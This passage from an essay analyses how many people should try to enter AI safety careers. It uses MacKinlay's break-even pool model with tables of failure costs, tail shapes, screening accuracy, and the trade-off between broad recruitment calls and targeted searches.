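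Urgency is a weaker reason to favour AI safety over another field when that field faces the same deadline. Abbey argues for more biosecurity training because she expects AI progress to make it much easier for a malicious person, or an AI system acting on its own, to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Masks and early-warning systems would then protect against one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so someone who expects powerful AI within three years has a reason to want them soon. Urgency also favours people who can contribute quickly, which is a better argument for moving an experienced machine-learning engineer into AI safety than for steering a biology student away from biology.

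Abbey concludes that biosecurity is now probably neglected, at the margin, relative to AI safety. This is an informal judgement about where additional effort should go, so AI could still be the greater danger overall. The first people in a field usually take the most valuable projects, leaving slightly less important work for each later arrival.

Suppose a field's achievement is R × ln(n), where n is the number of people working in it and R reflects how serious the risk is and how much people can do about it. One more person then adds about R/n, which is smaller in a larger field. If AI safety has ten times as many people as biosecurity, one more person adds more to AI safety than to biosecurity only if R is more than ten times as large for AI safety. If achievement instead grows with the square root of n, so that returns diminish more slowly, R has to be only about 3.2 times as large.

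Neither curve fits a very small field well. A lone specialist in air sterilisation may achieve little without engineers, manufacturers and officials to work with, so the tenth person may add more than the first. People who think AI is a hundred times as dangerous as biological risks will favour AI safety under either curve, and people who think the two risks are comparable will favour biosecurity. For those in between, the choice depends largely on how quickly good projects run out in AI safety, where mentors are already scarce and most of the extra entrants never get to start a project.

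## When the search is worth its price

A wider search gives the field better researchers but leaves more people without a job. Each extra entrant improves the group that employers hire by less than the one before, while the loss per entrant stays about the same, so beyond some point widening the search does more harm than good. Dan MacKinlay, whose example of Alice illustrated one person's choice, modelled that point for the whole field in the second half of *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (October 2025).

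### MacKinlay's model of the field

The model covers one year, in which n people try for a fixed number of seats, k. Each person's quality is the value of what they would produce in a year in the seat, and everyone's quality comes from the same distribution. Employers see each person's quality perfectly and hire the best k people. Entrants know the distribution but not their own place in it. Anyone who fails has spent a fixed time, L years, on the attempt.

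A failure costs c for each year it lasts. MacKinlay counts only the public good that the person stops producing, such as donations or useful work in their old job. For Alice, c is the $18,000 a year she used to donate, a little more than the $15,000 assumed earlier. He leaves out lost pay because he regards wages and private spending as transfers that don't affect the field.

With an exponential tail, one more entrant raises the output of the people hired by km/n a year, where m is the average quality of the pool. At a discount rate of d, that yearly gain is worth km/(nd) today. Since the number of seats is fixed, each extra entrant also adds exactly one failure, which costs c(1 − e^(−dL))/d today. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

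break-even pool size = km / [c(1 − e^(−dL))].

MacKinlay's heavy-tailed case uses a Fréchet distribution, whose upper tail follows a power law. With an exponent of 2 and the same average quality, an extra entrant adds about m√(k/πn) a year, so

break-even pool size = km² / (π[c(1 − e^(−dL))]²).

The table applies both formulas to 120 seats, with m at $100,000 a year, as MacKinlay assumes, and d at one-third.

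| Each failed attempt | Cost of one failure | Break-even pool, exponential | Break-even pool, heavy tail (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year, losing $18,000 a year in donations | $8,300 | 4,300 | 50,000 |
| Half a year, losing $50,000 a year with lost pay included | $23,000 | 1,600 | 6,500 |
| Half a year, losing $100,000 a year of useful work on another risk | $46,000 | 780 | 1,600 |
| Four hours, at $18,000 a year | $36 | 1 million | no practical limit |

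The first row shows MacKinlay's main result, that a heavy tail can justify a pool more than ten times as large as an exponential tail can. The exact figure depends on the distribution, since a pure power law with the same exponent and average gives about 39,000 instead of 50,000. MacKinlay says nobody knows which kind of tail the field has.

The loss from each failure matters just as much. Doubling it halves the break-even pool in the exponential case and quarters it in the heavy-tailed case, which is why the heavy tail's advantage shrinks from more than tenfold in the first row to about twofold in the third. The third row also overstates the break-even pool when only some entrants come from other risk fields. If a biosecurity specialist wins the seat and the person they displace returns to a software job, biosecurity loses the specialist for as long as the specialist stays in AI safety,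 and the model leaves out that loss.

MacKinlay warns that without a heavy tail, attracting more applicants probably does net harm. This holds only if the extra applicants make long attempts. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. If they did nothing more than apply, the last row of the table applies and the pool was nowhere near too large. If one applicant in 20 also left a job for half a year, the average cost would be about $450, over 90% of it from the people who left jobs, and the break-even pool in the exponential case would be about 80,000. Whether the present intake is too large therefore depends mostly on how many people leave jobs, and they have not been counted.

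Overshooting the best pool size reduces the net gain only slightly at first. In the exponential case with $18,000 a year at stake, a pool of 8,700 yields 88% of the net gain from a pool of 4,300. The pool has to exceed about 23,000 before the search does worse than giving the seats to the first 120 people who ask.

### Waiting for the benefit

The losses from failures come now, while the benefits of better researchers come later, so people who expect little time for useful human research should want a smaller pool. At a discount rate of 1, which suits someone who expects about a year of such research, the exponential figure in the first row falls from 4,300 to 1,700, and at a rate of 0.1 it rises to 13,700.

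The model also assumes that people are fully productive from the day they are hired. If they need three years to become productive, their output is worth 37% as much today at the original discount rate. The break-even pool then falls to about 1,600 in the exponential case, and from 50,000 to about 6,800 in the heavy-tailed case.

One commenter in a discussion of Bergal's article for Multiplier expects AI systems to outperform top human experts by 2028, and said they would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful, especially with AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. That may be true of some recruits, but the argument for a very wide search depends on future leaders of the field, who usually take longest to develop.

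### Errors in selection

MacKinlay calls perfect recognition a strong, optimistic assumption and wonders about modelling a noisy search, which the screening formula used earlier makes possible. With log-normal quality (s = 1), 120 seats, half-year attempts and a loss of $18,000 a year, the break-even pool is about 13,500 if employers recognise quality perfectly. It falls to 4,600 at a screening accuracy of 0.7, 2,200 at 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.3. At an accuracy of 0.5 and a loss of $100,000 a year, it is about 380.

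Selection errors therefore make the break-even pool much smaller, even though the distribution of quality is just as unequal. At an accuracy of 0.5, near the middle of the plausible range for MATS's applications, the pool is about a sixth of its size under perfect recognition. Better screening would enlarge it again, so screening is a complement to wide recruitment as well as an alternative.

Employers also cannot benefit from applications they do not read. MacKinlay leaves out the time employers spend reviewing because evidence from online labour markets suggests that they stop looking once they have too many candidates. This limits their reviewing time, but it contradicts the assumption that they compare everyone. If an employer reads only 500 of 670 applications, the other 170 applicants lose their time without improving the choice, however heavy the tail. MacKinlay suggests that employers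 with limited capacity pause applications after a certain number. This would waste less of applicants' time, although it would favour people who hear about vacancies early.

### Seats that newcomers can use

In both formulas, the break-even pool is proportional to the number of seats. In the first row of the table, it is 36 entrants per seat in the exponential case and 416 in the heavy-tailed case. If mentors can supervise only 60 of the 120 people hired, the pool should be half as large. A fellowship place that does not lead to further research work should not count as a seat, because the gain in the model comes from years of work after the hiring decision. If newcomers later become mentors and create more seats, a larger pool is worthwhile.

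However, *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports from interviews that some roles stayed unfilled for months despite hundreds of applicants. If nobody in the pool is good enough for a role, the first suitable newcomer displaces no one, so the field gains everything they produce, not just how much more they produce than the next-best candidate would. A wider search would then be worth more than it is in the model.

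But a wider search adds little if suitable people have already applied. One hiring manager in the interviews regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance, and some organisations preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. An interviewee with experience of large technology companies described a faster rule of making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. This gives up the chance of finding someone better later, which is a serious loss if a few candidates are far better than the rest, but a small one if the leading candidates are close.

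### Counting what entrants lose

Treating lost wages as a transfer is hard to defend. A transfer moves money from one person to another. When Alice spends six months applying for jobs, her old employer saves her salary but loses the software she would have written, and nobody else receives that software. Somebody may replace her, which reduces the loss, and a funder may care much less about commercial software than about AI safety. Either would justify discounting her lost pay, but not counting it as zero.

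The second row of the table includes it at MacKinlay's figure of $50,000 a year. At a more realistic $150,000, the break-even pool is only about 520 in the exponential case and 720 with the heavy tail. At that cost, a mass appeal to well-paid professionals to leave their jobs is a bad idea in both cases.

Grants for career changes move this cost from the entrant to a philanthropic funder, who could have spent the money on research. That is fairer to the entrant, and it makes the loss a public one even by MacKinlay's accounting. Unlike an organisation that only advertises the career, the funder also has a reason to choose carefully who should try.

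### Entrants who know something about themselves

A wide search leads to fewer failed attempts if people have any idea how good they would be at the work. Suppose everyone who hears about AI safety careers can tell whether they are in the top quarter of those who hear, and only that quarter try. The best 120 people still enter, but three-quarters of the failures never happen. In the exponential case, recruiters could then reach 17,000 people instead of 4,300 with the same number of half-year attempts. The average person hired would be 6.0 times as good as the average person reached, up from 4.6 times.

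The gain disappears if self-assessment is no better than chance, and it can turn into a loss if the strongest people underrate themselves and stay away. A short application can provide some of the missing information. Suppose everybody spends four hours on one, and only the top tenth by score go on to a half-year attempt. The average cost per applicant falls from $8,300 to about $870, so 42,000 people could apply and 4,200 go on for the same total cost. With a screening accuracy of 0.5, the application would reject about half of the best people. Even so, if employers judged the remaining candidates perfectly, their hires would be about a third better than under the original scheme.

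This depends on people keeping their jobs until they pass the first stage. MacKinlay advises applying for a few roles before resigning, and treats a funder's refusal of a career-transition grant as a reason not to quit. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends that applicants rejected by MATS who have no experience first try BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR. Someone who finds the work dull or too difficult during a BlueDot course loses about a week instead of several months.

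### Why individuals and the field stop at different points

Individual and collective incentives agree exactly in a simple case where entrants care only about the public good, know the shape of the tail, and take credit only for the difference between their output and that of the person they displace. MacKinlay shows that an entrant's chance of a seat multiplied by this difference equals the output that one more entrant adds to the field. These entrants therefore stop entering when the pool reaches the size that is best for the field.

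Many more people enter if they count everything they would do in the seat as their own contribution. With $18,000 a year at stake, the exponential pool grows to about 28,000, compared with a best size of 4,300. With the heavy tail, it grows to 200,000 instead of 50,000. Each entrant counts output that the field would mostly have received anyway, and ignores how their entry lowers everyone else's chances. Optimism about their own odds also leads too many people to enter.

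Private losses, by contrast, make the pool smaller. Suppose the entrants are all like Alice. They would lose $50,000 a year while searching, and a successful move would cost them $78,000 a year in pay and donations. If they value those losses fully and count only the gap, they stop entering once the pool reaches about 340 people in the exponential case and 3,600 with the heavy tail. In both cases, that is less than a tenth of the pool that is best for the public good.

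MacKinlay reaches the opposite conclusion for the heavy tail. In his example with 24 jobs a year, the best pool size is about 11,600 applicants, but people with Alice's costs keep entering until there are more than 178,000. He attributes this to cheap applications, estimating that another one costs Alice only about $690.

The figure of 178,000 comes from counting jobs more than once. Under MacKinlay's numbers, each application succeeds with probability 24/n, and Alice makes 12 applications in six months. If 178,000 people did the same, they would receive about 288 offers for 24 jobs. When applications take little effort, one person can gain by sending more than the others, but this doesn't create more jobs. If each entrant instead has a 24/n chance of getting any job during the search, people like Alice stop entering once the pool reaches about 700. The best pool, recalculated with an exponent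 of 2, is about 10,000. So the model predicts too few entrants of this kind, unless they overestimate their contribution or their chances.

People differ, however, in how much they give up by trying to enter the field, and this affects who enters as well as how many do. A student who would earn less elsewhere gains from a fellowship even if someone equally good would otherwise have had it. A senior engineer with a family loses a great deal by trying, even where the field would benefit. A general appeal will therefore tend to draw too many people with little to lose and too few with valuable experience. The surplus of students does little harm as long as they only have to fill in application forms.

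Recruiting organisations don't bear the losses from failed applications, and MacKinlay argues that this tempts them to maximise the number of applications, which is easy to see, instead of the quality of the eventual matches. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) mentions that his team at Open Philanthropy had a Slack emoji for celebrating growth in fellowship applications, though his larger point was that these programmes give funders a surprisingly high return. Growth in applications is good if each one takes a few hours, but it would be bad if many of the new applicants had resigned from their jobs to prepare, and an application count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

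### A broad call or a targeted search

Recruiters can also look for people who already show unusual promise and invite them individually. Suppose 2,200 people are already trying for 120 seats. Recruiters could double that pool with a broad call, or add the 100 invited people from the earlier example, who are on average twice as good as ordinary applicants. The table gives the net gain from each option in millions of dollars, again assuming half-year attempts and perfect selection. It leaves out the cost of advertising or finding people.

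| | Exponential | Heavy tail (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad call, each failure losing $18,000 a year | +7 | +54 |
| Targeted search, each failure losing $18,000 a year | +13 | +14 |
| Broad call, each failure losing $100,000 a year | −76 | −29 |
| Targeted search, each failure losing $100,000 a year | +9 | +11 |

The broad call is clearly better than the targeted search only when the tail is heavy and failures are cheap. When failures are expensive, the broad call does harm with either tail, while the targeted search still has a net benefit because it adds only 100 failures. In the exponential case with cheap failures, recruiters could spend up to about $58,000 finding each of the 100 people before the broad call became the better choice.

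These results depend on scouts finding people who really are twice as good. If their candidates are only one and a half times as good, the exponential gain at $18,000 a year falls to about $5 million, which is less than the gain from the broad call even if finding them costs nothing. Scouts could plausibly find people who are twice as good in fields with early records of ability, such as olympiad scores in mathematics. Few comparable records exist for people who might be good at AI governance or at founding organisations.

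Some programmes already combine the two methods. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* announced a funded research programme of three to six months for "exceptional STEM talent worldwide". It invited open applications until the end of 2024, asked readers to refer people, and recruited advisers to identify talent. Referrals cost the programme little, and the referrer has often seen the candidate's work.

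Other projects target experienced people. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a research group that wants fellows to start headhunting projects, for example to find entrepreneurial operators or people with industry experience of computing infrastructure. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* would start with workshops for mid-career professionals, pay for their move with a grant and then match them with advisers or co-founders. It acknowledges that this asks a lot of successful people, who would give up certainty for an unfamiliar field they learned about at a weekend workshop. Experienced recruits give up more than students do, so the rows with a $100,000 loss are the better guide here. A headhunter should also be able to tell the people they invite whether there is a seat for them, which would remove much of the risk.

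Holness-Tofts's group also considers very large bounties for impact, meant to imitate the rewards of founding a start-up. A bounty selects people based on what they have achieved, not on a forecast, so it avoids the errors of screening. But it pays only the winners. If it attracted 1,000 people who each worked for half a year, the losers would have worked unpaid, as in an open call.

Scouts tend to look in places they know. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as attendance at its events. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health reported hearing several times that former government employees are too rigid for the field. Targeted recruitment by people with these habits would produce a small pool of familiar candidates and might miss the unusual ones who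 are the reason for searching. Open applications help guard against this if the people reading them don't share the same assumptions.

A comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* gives an example of advertising and personal attention working together. A mid-career employee of another grantmaker had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years, but became serious about it only after seeing a Coefficient Giving vacancy on LinkedIn. A former classmate who worked at Coefficient Giving encouraged them to apply and sent links to career resources. Coefficient Giving rejected the applicant, who then followed up the links and completed a BlueDot course, which they think they would have been very unlikely to do without the classmate's help. The advertisement reached someone no scout had been looking for, and the classmate's attention kept them involved while they still had their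 old job.
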